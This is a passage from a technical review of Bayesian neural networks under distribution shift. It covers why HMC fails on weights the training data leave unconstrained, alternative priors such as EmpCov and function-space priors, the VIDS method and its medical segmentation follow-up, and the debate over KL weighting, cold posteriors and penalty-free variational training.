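These headline comparisons measure accuracy, not calibration. An appendix reports log-likelihood and ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where the results are more mixed. On average, the HMC networks did better than MAP on both measures. They did much worse than ensembles under heavy corruption, and at the highest intensity of pixelation and impulse noise (random black and white pixels) they also did worse than MAP. For the larger ResNet-20, HMC's average log-likelihood at the highest intensity was slightly worse than MAP's. So exact inference often made the predictions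 less accurate but somewhat better calibrated.

### Weights that the data never test

The corner pixels of every MNIST digit are black, with a value of zero. A first-layer weight attached to such a pixel is always multiplied by zero in training and cannot affect the fit. Call this weight w and all the others v. If the prior treats w as independent of v, Bayes' rule gives

p(w, v | D) ∝ p(D | v) p(v) p(w)

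If a corner pixel is zero in every training image, the likelihood does not contain its first-layer weight w, so the posterior of w is its prior, p(w) (Lemma 1 of Izmailov and colleagues). If that pixel is bright in a test image, each posterior sample multiplies its brightness by a random draw from p(w) and passes the result to the next layer.

The MAP solution sets w to the value with the highest prior density, which is zero for the usual priors, so the corner has no effect on its predictions. This happens without any evidence that corners are irrelevant. Ordinary training can be just as robust even without weight decay, because it leaves weights like w at their starting values, which are normally small. In experiments, starting from larger random values lowered accuracy on most corruptions.

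Proposition 2 extends the lemma to any linear dependence among the inputs. Suppose some weighted sum of the features is the same in every training example, and all first-layer weights and biases have independent N(0, α²) priors. The matching combination of each unit's weights and bias then keeps its N(0, α²) prior, while MAP sets it to zero. The proof rotates the input coordinates so that the constant combination becomes a single feature that is always zero. Rotation doesn't change a Gaussian prior with equal widths, so Lemma 1 applies. Proposition 3 extends the result to convolutional layers, which process an image in small patches. The dependence must hold across all patches, so black corners alone don't cause the problem.

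To check the theory, Izmailov and colleagues split the MNIST images into principal components, directions ordered by how much the training images vary along them. Along the directions with the least variation, the HMC weights were spread almost exactly as the prior specifies, and the MAP weights were close to zero. Adding noise to test images along the 50 least variable directions made HMC perform much worse but hardly affected MAP. When the noise was added along the 50 most variable directions, the two were about equally robust.

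This also explains why corruptions such as pixel noise do the most damage. Pixel noise adds variation in every direction, including directions in which the training images never varied, while moving a digit sideways leaves the patches mostly unchanged. Very small training sets should cause similar trouble, because few examples leave many directions undetermined. With 50 training digits, HMC reached 53.4% accuracy and MAP 66.4%. With 1,000, both reached about 90%.

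### How the same randomness produces doubt and error

A logistic regression shows the useful side of this behaviour. Suppose that its ordinary features give an input a logit of 2, and therefore a probability of 0.88 for the first class. One more feature was zero throughout training, so its weight w keeps an N(0, 1) prior. At test time, the feature has the value 3. The logit becomes 2 + 3w, which has mean 2 and variance 9. A standard approximation to the average probability is

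sigmoid(2/√(1 + 9π/8)) ≈ sigmoid(0.94) ≈ 0.72

Confidence falls from 0.88 to about 0.72, while the MAP solution, with w = 0, stays at 0.88. The distribution of logits is symmetric about 2, so the average probability stays above one half and the predicted class does not change, however large the feature becomes.

The Bayesian model's 0.72 is calibrated if the feature's true effect is as variable as the prior assumes, in which case MAP's 0.88 is overconfident. But if the feature is only sensor noise unrelated to the label, 0.88 is correct and the Bayesian model is underconfident.

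In a deep network, the same randomness can also change the predicted class. Suppose each of 1,000 ReLU units in a layer receives a signal of 1 from the ordinary features, plus the dead feature multiplied by an independent N(0, 1) weight. Let the logit be 6 minus four times the units' average output. In training, the dead feature is zero, so every unit outputs 1 and the logit is 2, as before.

When the dead feature is 3, the signals entering the units have mean 1 and standard deviation 3. The ReLU units set negative signals to zero, so the average output rises from 1 to 1.76. The logit falls to −1.05, and the probability of the original class drops from 0.88 to 0.26. The layer averages over 1,000 independent weights, which cancels most of the randomness, so the logit's standard deviation is only 0.26. Almost every draw from the posterior therefore gives the same changed answer, so comparing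 draws doesn't reveal the problem.

The example is artificial, but it shows why the effect of an undetermined weight depends on the layers that follow it. In a model that is linear in its weights, random weights with zero mean add variance to the logit but do not change its average. Izmailov and colleagues likewise prove that in Bayesian linear regression, the average prediction equals the MAP prediction even for shifted inputs. A nonlinear layer can turn variance into a change in the mean, which later layers process as if it were information about the image.

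### What variational training inherits

If the exact posterior has this fault, a variational distribution can also have it, or can avoid it by being inaccurate. Izmailov and colleagues work through both cases in an appendix. A Gaussian q with a full covariance matrix can represent the undetermined direction exactly, and its optimum there is the prior, so it is as fragile as HMC.

Mean-field inference cannot give one combination of weights a wide distribution while keeping the others narrow. In the earlier two-weight example, it cut the variance in the undetermined direction from 1 to about 0.02. This narrowness made it overconfident in that example, but it protects the predictions here. The exception is a feature that is always zero. A single weight then controls the undetermined direction, and mean-field inference leaves that weight with its prior distribution.

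The appendix compares the methods on MNIST with a fully connected network. The first column of its table is labeled "CIFAR-10", but the text and the accuracies are for MNIST. The Canny edges corruption replaces each digit with its outlines.

| Test images | MAP | Mean-field | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
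| Scale | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
| Canny edges | 68.0% | 70.0% | 63.3% |

Mean-field inference beats HMC by 19 points on Gaussian noise and 47 on brightness, and it beats MAP on the last three corruptions. These results only partly agree with the theory, which predicts that mean-field should fail like HMC when many pixels are always zero, as they are in MNIST. The appendix does not explain why mean-field did so well on noisy digits. The weights for the always-zero pixels may not have fully returned to the prior by the end of training, or the network may have pruned many of its units, as Trippe and Turner observed in their own networks.

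The table shows that a worse approximation can give better predictions under shift. It contains no calibration figures, so it does not establish whether the worse approximation also lowers confidence on unfamiliar inputs.

### Other priors on the weights

The most direct remedy is to make the prior narrow wherever the training inputs do not vary. Izmailov and colleagues do this with the EmpCov prior, named after the empirical covariance Σ of the inputs. The first layer's weights get the prior

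p(w) = N(0, αΣ + εI)

where α sets the overall scale, ε is a small positive constant and I is the identity matrix. Along a principal component in which the training data have variance s², the prior variance is αs² + ε. In a direction with no variation, only ε remains. For convolutional layers, Σ is the covariance of the image patches. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels, and the other layers keep an ordinary Gaussian prior.

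On noisy MNIST digits, the EmpCov prior raised a convolutional network's accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3%. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, it helped on most corruptions and on STL-10, and it was the only Bayesian variant that consistently matched deep ensembles on log-likelihood and ECE. Under the contrast corruption, the network with EmpCov still did worse than MAP.

EmpCov barely helped the convolutional network on brightened or foggy digits. Raising every pixel's brightness by c changes a filter's output by c times the sum of its weights, and a standard Gaussian prior lets this sum be large. Adding a Laplace prior that pulls each filter's sum towards zero fixed most of this problem but did not help with Gaussian noise. The two priors help with different corruptions, so choosing between them requires some idea of which shift to expect.

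The logistic example shows what EmpCov gives up. With ε = 0.01, the logit's variance at the new input is 0.09 instead of 9, and confidence stays at 0.88. EmpCov improves robustness by assuming that variation absent from the training inputs does not matter, and the MAP solution behaves as if the same were true. This assumption is good for pixel noise but bad for a feature that was constant in training by accident, such as a blood marker that was normal in every patient of the original study, because the uncertainty that EmpCov removes was justified there.

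EmpCov can also favour the wrong features. In one test, ten pixels in each training image encoded the digit's label, but at test time they carried no information about it. These pixels vary a lot across the training images, so EmpCov allows large weights on them. A fully connected network scored 87.0% with EmpCov and 90.8% with the plain Gaussian prior, and its log-likelihood was much worse with EmpCov.

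Heavy-tailed priors, such as the Laplace and Student-t distributions, have a different motivation, which is that the weights of ordinarily trained networks have heavier tails than a Gaussian. But Lemma 1 does not depend on the prior's shape, so a weight that the training data do not constrain still keeps its prior. In the MNIST tests, Student-t priors matched or beat MAP on shifted, rotated and rescaled digits but still failed on noise, brightness and fog. None of the four prior families tested closed the gap to MAP on every corruption.

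*Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (Arnstad, Storvik and colleagues, 2026) puts a spike-and-slab prior on each weight, whereas Jantre and colleagues put one on whole units. Under this prior, a weight is exactly zero with probability 1 − π and is otherwise drawn from a Gaussian, the slab. HMC cannot sample from the resulting posterior because the spike has no gradient. The paper's sampler instead moves each weight at constant speed and reverses its direction at random times, at a rate that depends on the gradient of the posterior. A weight that reaches zero stays there for a random time with mean (1 − π)/(π p(0)), where p(0) is the slab's density at zero. With π = 0.1 and an N(0, 1) slab, the mean is about 23 time units. The share of time that a weight spends at zero estimates the posterior probability that it is zero.

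Lemma 1 applies here too, so an untested weight keeps its spike-and-slab prior and, with π = 0.1, is zero in 90% of draws. In the logistic example, confidence at the new input would be about 0.86, and the logit's variance would be 0.9. Arnstad and colleagues report that sparse networks can be more robust to input noise than dense ones. In a one-dimensional regression with 60 data points, the dense networks added spurious wiggles to the flat parts of a curve and quickly became uncertain beyond the data, while the sparse ones followed the flat parts closely. As with EmpCov, the greater stability comes from assuming more strongly that untested weights do nothing.

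### Priors over functions

People rarely have beliefs about a single weight, but they may have beliefs about predictions, for example that a model should be unsure about inputs unlike any it has seen. Function-space methods state the prior in those terms. *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) proposed an objective that keeps the fit term of the ELBO but measures the KL divergence between distributions over functions:

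E_q[ln p(D | f)] − KL(q(f) ‖ p(f))

A function has a value at infinitely many inputs, so the KL term needs a definition that can be computed. *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* (2020) explains that the KL term equals the supremum, over all finite sets of inputs, of the ordinary KL divergence between the outputs at those inputs. In practice, one evaluates the divergence at a limited set of points, some from the training data and some from elsewhere.

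For example, at a point away from the data, suppose the prior gives the logit a mean of 0 and a variance of 10, and q gives it a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The divergence at that point is 3.15 nats. If q's standard deviation is 3 instead, the divergence falls to 0.20 nats. The penalty therefore pushes the network directly toward uncertainty at this input, without needing a label. With an ordinary prior on weights, this push is only indirect, through the widths of the distributions over many individual weights.

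A posterior over functions still depends on its prior. *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* shows that the divergence between the exact posterior and the prior equals their divergence at the observed inputs alone. Given the function's values at those inputs, its values elsewhere have the same distribution under the posterior as under the prior. This is the counterpart of Lemma 1. The benefit of working with functions is that the modeller deliberately chooses how the prior behaves away from the data.

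The KL term in this approach can also be infinite. *On Sparse variational methods and the Kullback-Leibler divergence between stochastic processes* (2015) explains that this happens if q gives positive probability to an event with probability zero under the prior. Distributions over functions easily meet this condition. For example, if q contains only straight lines f(x) = wx, the output at x = 2 is always exactly twice the output at x = 1. A typical Gaussian process prior lets the two outputs vary separately, so it gives that exact ratio probability zero. The divergence at just these two inputs is then infinite, whatever distribution q gives w. A neural network with a finite number of weights has the same problem when compared with such a prior at enough inputs.

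*Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces* (2022) avoids this by replacing the KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. But the new objective lacks the usual justification, because maximising it no longer brings q as close as possible to the exact posterior in KL divergence.

Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, keep the KL divergence and restrict the prior instead. They generate both q and the prior from the same network architecture with different distributions over its weights. Passing two distributions through the same function cannot increase the divergence between them, so

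KL(q(f) ‖ p(f)) ≤ KL(q(w) ‖ p(w))

The right-hand side is finite for ordinary Gaussians, and so the left-hand side is too.

Their method still needs two approximations. It treats the network's output as a linear function of small changes in the weights, which makes the outputs at any set of points Gaussian and gives the divergence a closed form. It then replaces the supremum with the largest divergence found among a few randomly drawn sets of "context points", an estimate that Rudner and colleagues call crude. The linear approximation is most accurate when the weights have small variances, but the method is meant to produce high variance away from the data.

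Rudner and colleagues report better accuracy, robustness to distribution shift and detection of shifted inputs than a range of Bayesian and other methods, including on a medical diagnosis task. However, the user must choose where the context points come from, and that choice determines where the network learns to make uncertain predictions. Context points should help more if they resemble the eventual shift, which matters for OOD detection.

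### A prior that depends on the test input

All of these priors are fixed before the test input arrives. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, Slavutsky and Blei (2025) argue that this is the real mistake. They write that under a fixed prior, a new input "does not alter the posterior, and consequently does not affect the predictive uncertainty." Their method, VIDS (variational inference under distribution shifts), makes the prior depend on both the training inputs and the test input x*.

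The first half of the quoted claim is true, but the second does not follow. Predictive uncertainty depends on both the posterior and the input. In the logistic example, the posterior is the same for every test input, yet the logit's variance is 0 when the dead feature is 0, 9 when it is 3, and 36 when it is 6. Izmailov and colleagues show that uncertainty in linear regression also grows as an input moves away from the subspace containing the training data. Slavutsky and Blei's motivating example is a logistic regression in which one feature hardly varies in training, and an ordinary posterior with a fixed prior would already become less certain when that feature varies more at test time. A fixed prior still does not guarantee that uncertainty will rise by the right amount, and mean-field approximations often prevent it from rising enough.

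The VIDS prior for a classifier with weights θ is

p(θ | x₁, …, x_N, x*) ∝ exp( Σᵢ Σ_y ln p(y | xᵢ, θ) + Σ_y ln p(y | x*, θ) )

where Σ_y adds up all the possible labels. This is the same as inventing one example of every class at each training input and one of every class at x*, which pulls the predictions at all these inputs towards equal probabilities.

With two classes, the formula weighs each real label against two invented ones, one per class. If an input's class is unambiguous, the product of the prior and the likelihood is highest when the network gives that class a probability of 2/3. With ten classes, that probability falls to 2/11, or 18%. A classifier that followed Bayes' rule with this prior would be very unsure about its own training data, a consequence the paper does not discuss.

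Slavutsky and Blei avoid this outcome by weighting the KL term at 0.001 on CIFAR-10 and between 0.005 and 0.01 elsewhere. At 0.001, each real label counts as much as 1,000 invented ones of the same class, and the preferred probability rises to 99.1%. VIDS therefore depends on a heavily down-weighted prior to work well on familiar data.

In the dead-feature example, the real labels don't constrain w, so its posterior equals the prior even when the KL weight is small. The only factor containing w comes from the invented labels at x*, so the logit there has a distribution centred on 0 and the average probability is exactly 0.5, whether the feature's value is 3 or 0.003. A fixed N(0, 1) prior would leave confidence at 0.88 for the smaller value. If the feature varies a little in training, the invented labels at the training inputs also constrain w, and the response becomes more gradual. The adaptive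 prior therefore adds doubt, but not always in proportion to the size of the shift.

VIDS approximates this posterior. It trains a network in the ordinary way and then freezes all but the last layer. A second network, the inference network, takes the average of the training inputs' features and the features of x*, and outputs the mean and variance of a mean-field Gaussian over the last layer's weights. Training the inference network requires examples of shifted inputs, which are usually unavailable, so VIDS creates "synthetic environments" by drawing small random samples from the training set. Some samples will be unrepresentative by chance, and these serve as the shifts.

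Slavutsky and Blei prove that with enough samples, at least one will come close to the test distribution. The proof assumes that test inputs fall only in regions that contain training inputs, which excludes the new directions that cause HMC's failures. The number of samples needed also grows very quickly with the required precision.

### How VIDS performed

Slavutsky and Blei compared VIDS on real images with three methods that estimate uncertainty from an input's distance to the training data. Two of them, SNGP and DUE, attach a Gaussian process to a neural network, and the third, DUL, raises uncertainty where training inputs are sparse. VIDS was the most accurate in three experiments with corrupted CIFAR-10 images and three with photographs of faces. It also had the lowest or nearly the lowest error in three small regression problems.

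None of the three baselines is a variational network with a fixed prior, so the experiments cannot show whether VIDS's advantage comes from the adaptive prior, the synthetic environments or the small KL weight. The baselines also do not include deep ensembles.

The CIFAR-10 experiments also test a milder shift than their name suggests. About 500 of the 5,000 training images (10%) already had the corruption, blur or low contrast, that affected 90% of the test images. The networks had therefore trained on labeled examples of the corruption, and only its frequency changed at test time.

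Even so, the synthetic environments hardly resembled the test set. Each contained 20 test images drawn at random from the training set, of which two were corrupted on average. The chance that 18 or more were corrupted, as in the real test set, is less than one in a thousand trillion. With ten environments at each of 25 training steps, the most corrupted environment would typically have had six or seven corrupted images. The environments did include individual corrupted images as test inputs, and that may be what helped VIDS.

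The main results on real data are accuracy for classification and root-mean-square error for regression, neither of which measures uncertainty. The only calibration figures are in an appendix and come from an artificial problem with one input feature. The training data had no examples between 0.3 and 0.7, and the test data covered the whole range from 0 to 1. VIDS had a calibration error of 0.011, compared with 0.018 for DUL, 0.034 for DUE and 0.099 for SNGP. VIDS and DUL were equally accurate, at 90.0%. This result favours VIDS on a problem where one can see what the uncertainty should be, but it is weak evidence for a claim about neural networks under distribution shift.

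### From adult hearts to infant hearts

Fischer and Özkan Elsen (2026) have since tested the method in a more demanding medical application. In *VIDS-Seg*, they adapted it to segmentation, which means marking the pixels of an image that belong to an object, here the heart's left ventricle in ultrasound recordings. They trained only on adults and tested on children. As in VIDS, most of the network stays frozen, and only a small final layer has random weights.

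All methods marked the ventricle well in children aged one or over, with an overlap score (Dice) above 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. In infants, the score fell to about 0.84 or 0.85, so Fischer and Özkan Elsen treat infants as the shifted group. They judged each method's uncertainty estimates by the correlation, for each image, between a map of the model's uncertainty and a map of its errors. The baselines were an ensemble of ten networks and PHiSeg, which models disagreement between human annotators. The table gives the average correlation before and after temperature scaling fitted on adults.

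| Method | Older children | Older children, scaled | Infants | Infants, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHiSeg | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Ensemble | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| VIDS-Seg | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

VIDS-Seg is clearly the best at locating its errors, and rescaling the ensemble's confidence does not close the gap. It is also the best at identifying infants whose hearts pump too little blood, with an AUROC of 0.94 against 0.90 for the ensemble. This test is better evidence than the original experiments because it includes a strong baseline and a shift that arises in hospitals.

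This result is weaker evidence that the adaptive prior is the cause. If that prior worked by responding to unfamiliar patients, the advantage over the ensemble should be larger for infants than for older children, but it is slightly smaller (0.13 versus 0.15, or 0.08 versus 0.11 after scaling). The correlation also concerns where uncertainty lies within an image. Doubling the uncertainty of every pixel would leave it unchanged, so it cannot show whether the model becomes more uncertain about infants overall, which is what the adaptive prior is supposed to achieve.

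Fischer and Özkan Elsen repeat the claim that a posterior with a fixed prior cannot raise uncertainty for distant inputs, but they did not test it. A test would have required one more model, with the same frozen network and random final layer but an ordinary Gaussian prior. They set the KL weight to 0.1, so their prior, too, had less influence than Bayes' rule prescribes.

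## The case for weakening or removing the KL penalty

Several of the experiments described so far gave the KL penalty much less weight than Bayes' rule prescribes. Slavutsky and Blei multiplied it by 0.001 on CIFAR-10, and Fadel and colleagues multiplied it by as little as 0.000001. Some researchers see this scaling as a correction that large networks need, and others drop the penalty entirely.

### A budget in nats

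A classifier that assigns probability 1/10 to each of ten classes has a log-likelihood of about −115,000 nats (−50,000 × ln 10) on 50,000 images. The fit term of the ELBO cannot exceed zero, so any q with a better ELBO than this classifier must have a KL penalty below 115,000 nats. In a network of ten million weights, that is an average of less than 0.0115 nats per weight.

Under an N(0, 1) prior, 0.0115 nats is enough to move a weight's mean from 0 to 0.15, or to reduce its standard deviation from 1 to about 0.9, but not both. Alternatively, about 60,000 weights could have the mean of 0.5 and standard deviation of 0.1 from the earlier example, if the other 99.4% stayed at the prior. Those other weights would be random numbers that add noise to every signal passing through them. Multiplying the penalty by 0.001 allows 11.5 nats per weight, which is enough for each weight to have a precise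 value.

Part of the problem is the mean-field family, so this arithmetic does not show that Bayes' rule is wrong. In the two-weight model, with the means at zero, the exact posterior has a KL of 1.8 nats from the prior, while the best mean-field q has a KL of 3.0 nats and fits the data less well. A prior centred on useful weights would also reduce the penalty.

### KL weight, temperature and effective sample size

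With a KL weight κ, the training objective becomes

E_q[ln p(D | w)] − κ KL(q ‖ p(w))

Setting κ = 1 gives the ELBO. Dividing the whole expression by κ does not change which q is best, and it gives the ordinary ELBO for a likelihood raised to the power 1/κ. The target is therefore the tempered posterior, which is proportional to

p(D | w)^(1/κ) p(w)

The effective sample size is N/κ, because each example counts 1/κ times.

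A temperature T also changes the prior. The cold posterior, with T below 1, is proportional to

[p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T)

The matching variational objective is

E_q[ln p(D | w)] + E_q[ln p(w)] + T H[q]

where H[q] is the entropy of q. Lowering T reduces only the reward for spread. Lowering κ reduces that reward and also weakens the prior's pull on the means. With a zero-mean Gaussian prior, the two are the same after a change of prior: a temperature of T with prior variance σ₀² gives the same posterior as a KL weight of T with prior variance Tσ₀². In IVON, raising λ while keeping the weight decay δ fixed lowers the temperature, because it shrinks every variance by the same factor.

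The difference matters under distribution shift. The table gives the two-weight model's output variance at a familiar input, (1, 1), and a shifted one, (3, −3).

| Setting | Exact, (1, 1) | Exact, (3, −3) | Mean-field, (1, 1) | Mean-field, (3, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.020 | 18 | 0.039 | 0.35 |
| KL weight 0.1 | 0.002 | 18 | 0.004 | 0.036 |
| Temperature 0.1 | 0.002 | 1.8 | 0.004 | 0.035 |

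If q can represent the exact posterior, a smaller KL weight reduces uncertainty only where the data constrain the weights, while a lower temperature reduces it everywhere. With a mean-field q, this difference disappears, and either change makes q ten times less uncertain at the shifted input.

In regression, a KL weight has a simple Bayesian interpretation. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (2026) notes that, for linear networks, the tempered posterior is the exact posterior of the same model with its noise variance multiplied by the temperature. Someone who uses κ = 0.1 may believe that the labels have a tenth of the noise variance the model assumed. This interpretation does not carry over directly to classification, because class probabilities raised to a power no longer sum to 1.

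### The cold-posterior experiments

The strongest challenge to the standard weighting came from Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* They used stochastic-gradient sampling instead of a variational family. This method follows minibatch gradients with momentum and adds random noise at every step, in an amount that depends on T. Without the noise, its basic version is ordinary SGD.

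They ran the sampler on a ResNet-20 with CIFAR-10 for 1,500 passes through the data and averaged the predictions of 27 saved networks. At T = 1, the average predicted worse than a single SGD-trained network, which was 92.2% accurate. Accuracy and log-likelihood improved substantially once T fell below 0.1. Even at T = 0.0001, where each image counts as 10,000 copies of itself, the average did better than the SGD-trained network. Lower temperatures also improved the Brier score and the ECE. For a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

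Wenzel and colleagues found the same practice throughout the literature. Earlier variational papers had used KL weights from 1/2 down to 0.00001, and several sampling papers had lowered the temperature, at least one because of an implementation mistake. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian neural network that performed well at T = 1.

An inaccurate sampler could have produced the cold posterior effect, so Wenzel and colleagues tested theirs on synthetic data generated from the prior of a small network. Bayes' rule is optimal on average for such data, and both their sampler and HMC did best at T = 1. On real data, temperatures below 1 remained best at every batch size they tried, so minibatch noise is an unlikely cause. These checks are reassuring, but agreement with HMC on networks with ten units per layer does not guarantee accuracy on ResNet-20. Izmailov and colleagues also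 found that HMC at T = 1 beat the MAP solution on clean CIFAR-10 images. The Bayes posterior of an image classifier is therefore not always poor, and the effect must come partly from how Wenzel and colleagues set up their model.

### Rival explanations

Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the prior was at fault. They drew networks from their N(0, 1) prior and found that each one assigned most of its probability to the same few classes for every training image, which is an implausible assumption to make before seeing the labels. But changing the prior's width did not remove the effect, and experiments with smaller training sets were inconclusive. With less data, the Bayesian ResNet-20 lost less performance than SGD did, while the Bayesian film-review network lost more. The best temperature also fell as they made simple networks deeper or wider, which suggests that the prior harms larger networks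 more.

Laurence Aitchison argued in 2021 that the usual likelihood is wrong because benchmark data sets contain mostly images that are easy to label. In a simple example, three people label each image, and the curators keep it only if all three agree. If each person says "cat" with probability 0.8 and "dog" with probability 0.2, they all say "cat" with probability 0.512 and all say "dog" with probability 0.008. The correct likelihood of a "cat" label is then 0.8³ instead of 0.8, which is what a KL weight of 1/3 gives. These tempered probabilities do not sum to 1 because the remaining 0.48 is the probability that the three people disagree and the image is left out. This argument can justify moderate tempering, but a temperature of 0.0001 would require 10,000 people to agree on every image.

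In a related argument from 2022, Sanyam Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that the standard classification likelihood cannot represent a belief that the labels are almost free of noise, and that tempering is one way to add this belief. A likelihood that includes it directly should then need less tempering. On both accounts, a cold posterior corrects the model instead of violating Bayes' rule.

Data augmentation has a similar effect. The usual loss averages over mirrored and cropped copies, so each image still counts once, although the network has to fit many versions of it. This averaging flattens the likelihood, and a lower temperature sharpens it. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) cites *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) among the studies that trace the benefit of a lower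 temperature to augmentation. Augmentation cannot be the only cause, because Wenzel and colleagues augmented their photographs but describe the film-review model's likelihood as free of such techniques, and that model also needed a lower temperature.

Others describe the problem as underfitting, meaning that predictions at T = 1 are not confident enough even on familiar data. Odgers and colleagues agree and offer a cause that applies when the prior and likelihood are both correct. They study linear regression with a Gaussian prior that has the same variance in every direction. They prove that the predictive variance under mean-field inference, averaged over the training inputs, is at least as large as under the exact posterior. They also prove that the ratio of mean-field variance to exact variance, averaged over the posterior's principal directions, is exactly 1. So if mean-field inference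 overstates uncertainty in some directions, it must understate it in others.

In the two-weight model, the ratio of mean-field to exact variance is 1.98 along (1, 1) and 0.02 along (1, −1). Matching the exact variance therefore requires a temperature of about 0.5 at a familiar input but 51 at (3, −3). With 1,024 weights and the same amount of information in a single direction, the mean-field variance hardly differs from the prior's. The required temperatures are about 0.01 for familiar inputs and 1.1 for inputs at right angles to the training data.

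Odgers and colleagues found the same pattern on real regression problems with 500 fixed features, for which they could compute the exact posterior. The temperature that brought mean-field predictions closest to the exact ones was always below 1 on test data like the training set, and always higher, often above 1, on shifted test data. In a small demonstration with IVON, a network with 512 units per layer was much less certain about familiar inputs than one with 16. This explanation cannot account for the results of Wenzel and colleagues, however, because their sampler does not treat the weights as independent.

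By 2026, few researchers were still looking for a single cause. Odgers and colleagues explicitly accept the earlier explanations and add their own. *Priors Matter* (2025) also cites a proof that tempering does not affect predictive performance under certain conditions, including a large sample. Networks with more weights than examples may not meet these conditions, and an agent that starts with no data does not. In the same paper's reinforcement learning experiments, agents in simple video games did better the colder their posteriors were. Cooling therefore has a well-established practical benefit in some settings, although the reasons differ between them.

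### Temperature on shifted inputs

None of these explanations implies that a temperature chosen on familiar data will suit shifted data. The results of Odgers and colleagues suggest that it will not, as do those of Trinh and colleagues, whose networks needed more added entropy, and so a hotter posterior, as corruptions became more severe.

The failures of HMC on noisy images suggest that cooling the posterior could help. In the earlier example with 1,000 ReLU units, random weights on a dead feature cut the probability of the original class to 0.26. At a temperature of T = 0.01, those weights would have a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, and the probability would stay at 0.88. A KL weight of 0.01 would not help if q could represent the exact posterior, because the data do not constrain these weights, so they would keep their prior standard deviation of 1.

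Cooling therefore removes both harmful randomness and justified uncertainty, much as EmpCov does. Odgers and colleagues also judge a temperature by how closely it reproduces the exact posterior, which is the wrong target if that posterior fails under shift. The evidence on tempering for corrupted images is mixed, and most comparisons between methods change the variational family, the prior or the optimiser as well as the KL weight.

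### Training without a penalty

*Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization* (Wenger, Coker et al., 2025) removes the penalty altogether. Its method, Implicit Bias Variational Inference (IBVI), minimises only the expected training loss, E_q[−ln p(D | w)]. A q that puts all its probability on one best-fitting set of weights minimises this loss. But a network with more weights than training examples usually has many perfect fits, so a q that spreads over them can also minimise the loss and still represent uncertainty. The solution that gradient descent reaches depends on where it starts.

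The two-weight model shows how this works. Write the weights as w = μ + Sz, where z holds two independent standard normal numbers, and start with μ = 0 and S equal to the identity matrix, so that q begins as the N(0, 1) prior. For the training input x = (1, 1) with label y, the expected squared error is

(x·μ − y)² + ‖Sᵀx‖²

The gradient with respect to S is 2xxᵀS, so every column of S can move only along (1, 1). Training removes the variance in that direction and leaves the variance along (1, −1) unchanged. After training, the output variance is 0 at the training input and 18 at (3, −3), both the same as under the exact posterior.

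For linear regression with more weights than examples, Wenger and colleagues prove that, among all the distributions with the lowest training loss, gradient descent finds the one closest to its starting distribution in 2-Wasserstein distance. For a single Gaussian weight, the square of this distance is

(μ − μ₀)² + (σ − σ₀)²

Shrinking σ from 1 to 0 therefore adds only 1, whereas the KL divergence would be infinite. The result also holds for stochastic gradient descent and for training with momentum. The final q is the distribution one would get by drawing many linear models from the prior and training each separately, so in this case IBVI amounts to an infinitely large ensemble.

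The result for classification is similar but needs more assumptions, including that a linear boundary can separate the two classes. The mean converges to the direction that separates them with the widest margin, and uncertainty at the training points falls to zero. However, the mean's length keeps growing during training, which makes the predictions increasingly confident. Wenger and colleagues therefore apply temperature scaling after training, using held-out data.

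They compared IBVI with five-network ensembles, temperature scaling, SWAG, Laplace approximations and mean-field inference on four image data sets. For all but MNIST, they used a ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet and learned a distribution over only the first and last layers' parameters. IBVI trained with one draw per step and needed as little as 10% more memory than an ordinary network. The mean-field baseline needed eight draws and a KL coefficient inversely proportional to the number of parameters. In terms of the earlier budget, that rule allows the same number of nats per parameter in a network of any size.

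On ordinary test images, the ensembles were the most accurate, and IBVI was about as accurate as the other methods. IBVI, the ensembles and temperature scaling had the best calibration. On images with 15 corruptions at maximum severity, the ensembles generally made the fewest errors and IBVI the next fewest, but IBVI had better log-likelihood and calibration than the ensembles on every data set.

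This is the best evidence so far that a variational method can do well under shift without the KL penalty. It is weaker evidence about what caused the improvement. IBVI's results include temperature scaling, which Wenger and colleagues do not report applying to the ensembles. Temperature scaling alone also gave consistently good uncertainty on corrupted images. The experiments also did not include inputs from unknown classes, where the variance that IBVI preserves away from the training data should matter most.

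### Learning rate and number of draws

If the optimiser takes over the prior's role, its settings become part of the model. Marusic, Wenger and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Edge of Stability in Variational Training Without Priors*, examine the learning rate η and the number M of weight draws per training step, focusing on sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. In a direction with curvature h, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηh. If h exceeds 2/η, the steps overshoot the minimum by more each time, so training cannot settle there. In practice, sharpness tends to rise during training until it hovers near this limit, known as the edge of stability.

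Random draws make the gradient noisier and lower the limit to about

(2/η) / (1 + 1/(Mγ))

where γ is the ratio of signal to noise in a gradient from a single draw. With η = 0.01 and γ = 1, the limit is 200 without sampling noise, 188 with 16 draws and 100 with one. Larger learning rates and fewer draws therefore both lead to flatter minima, which many researchers associate with better generalisation. Marusic and colleagues derive exact conditions for linear regression and extend part of the result to smooth losses in general. The theory does not cover minibatches or momentum, which their main experiments use.

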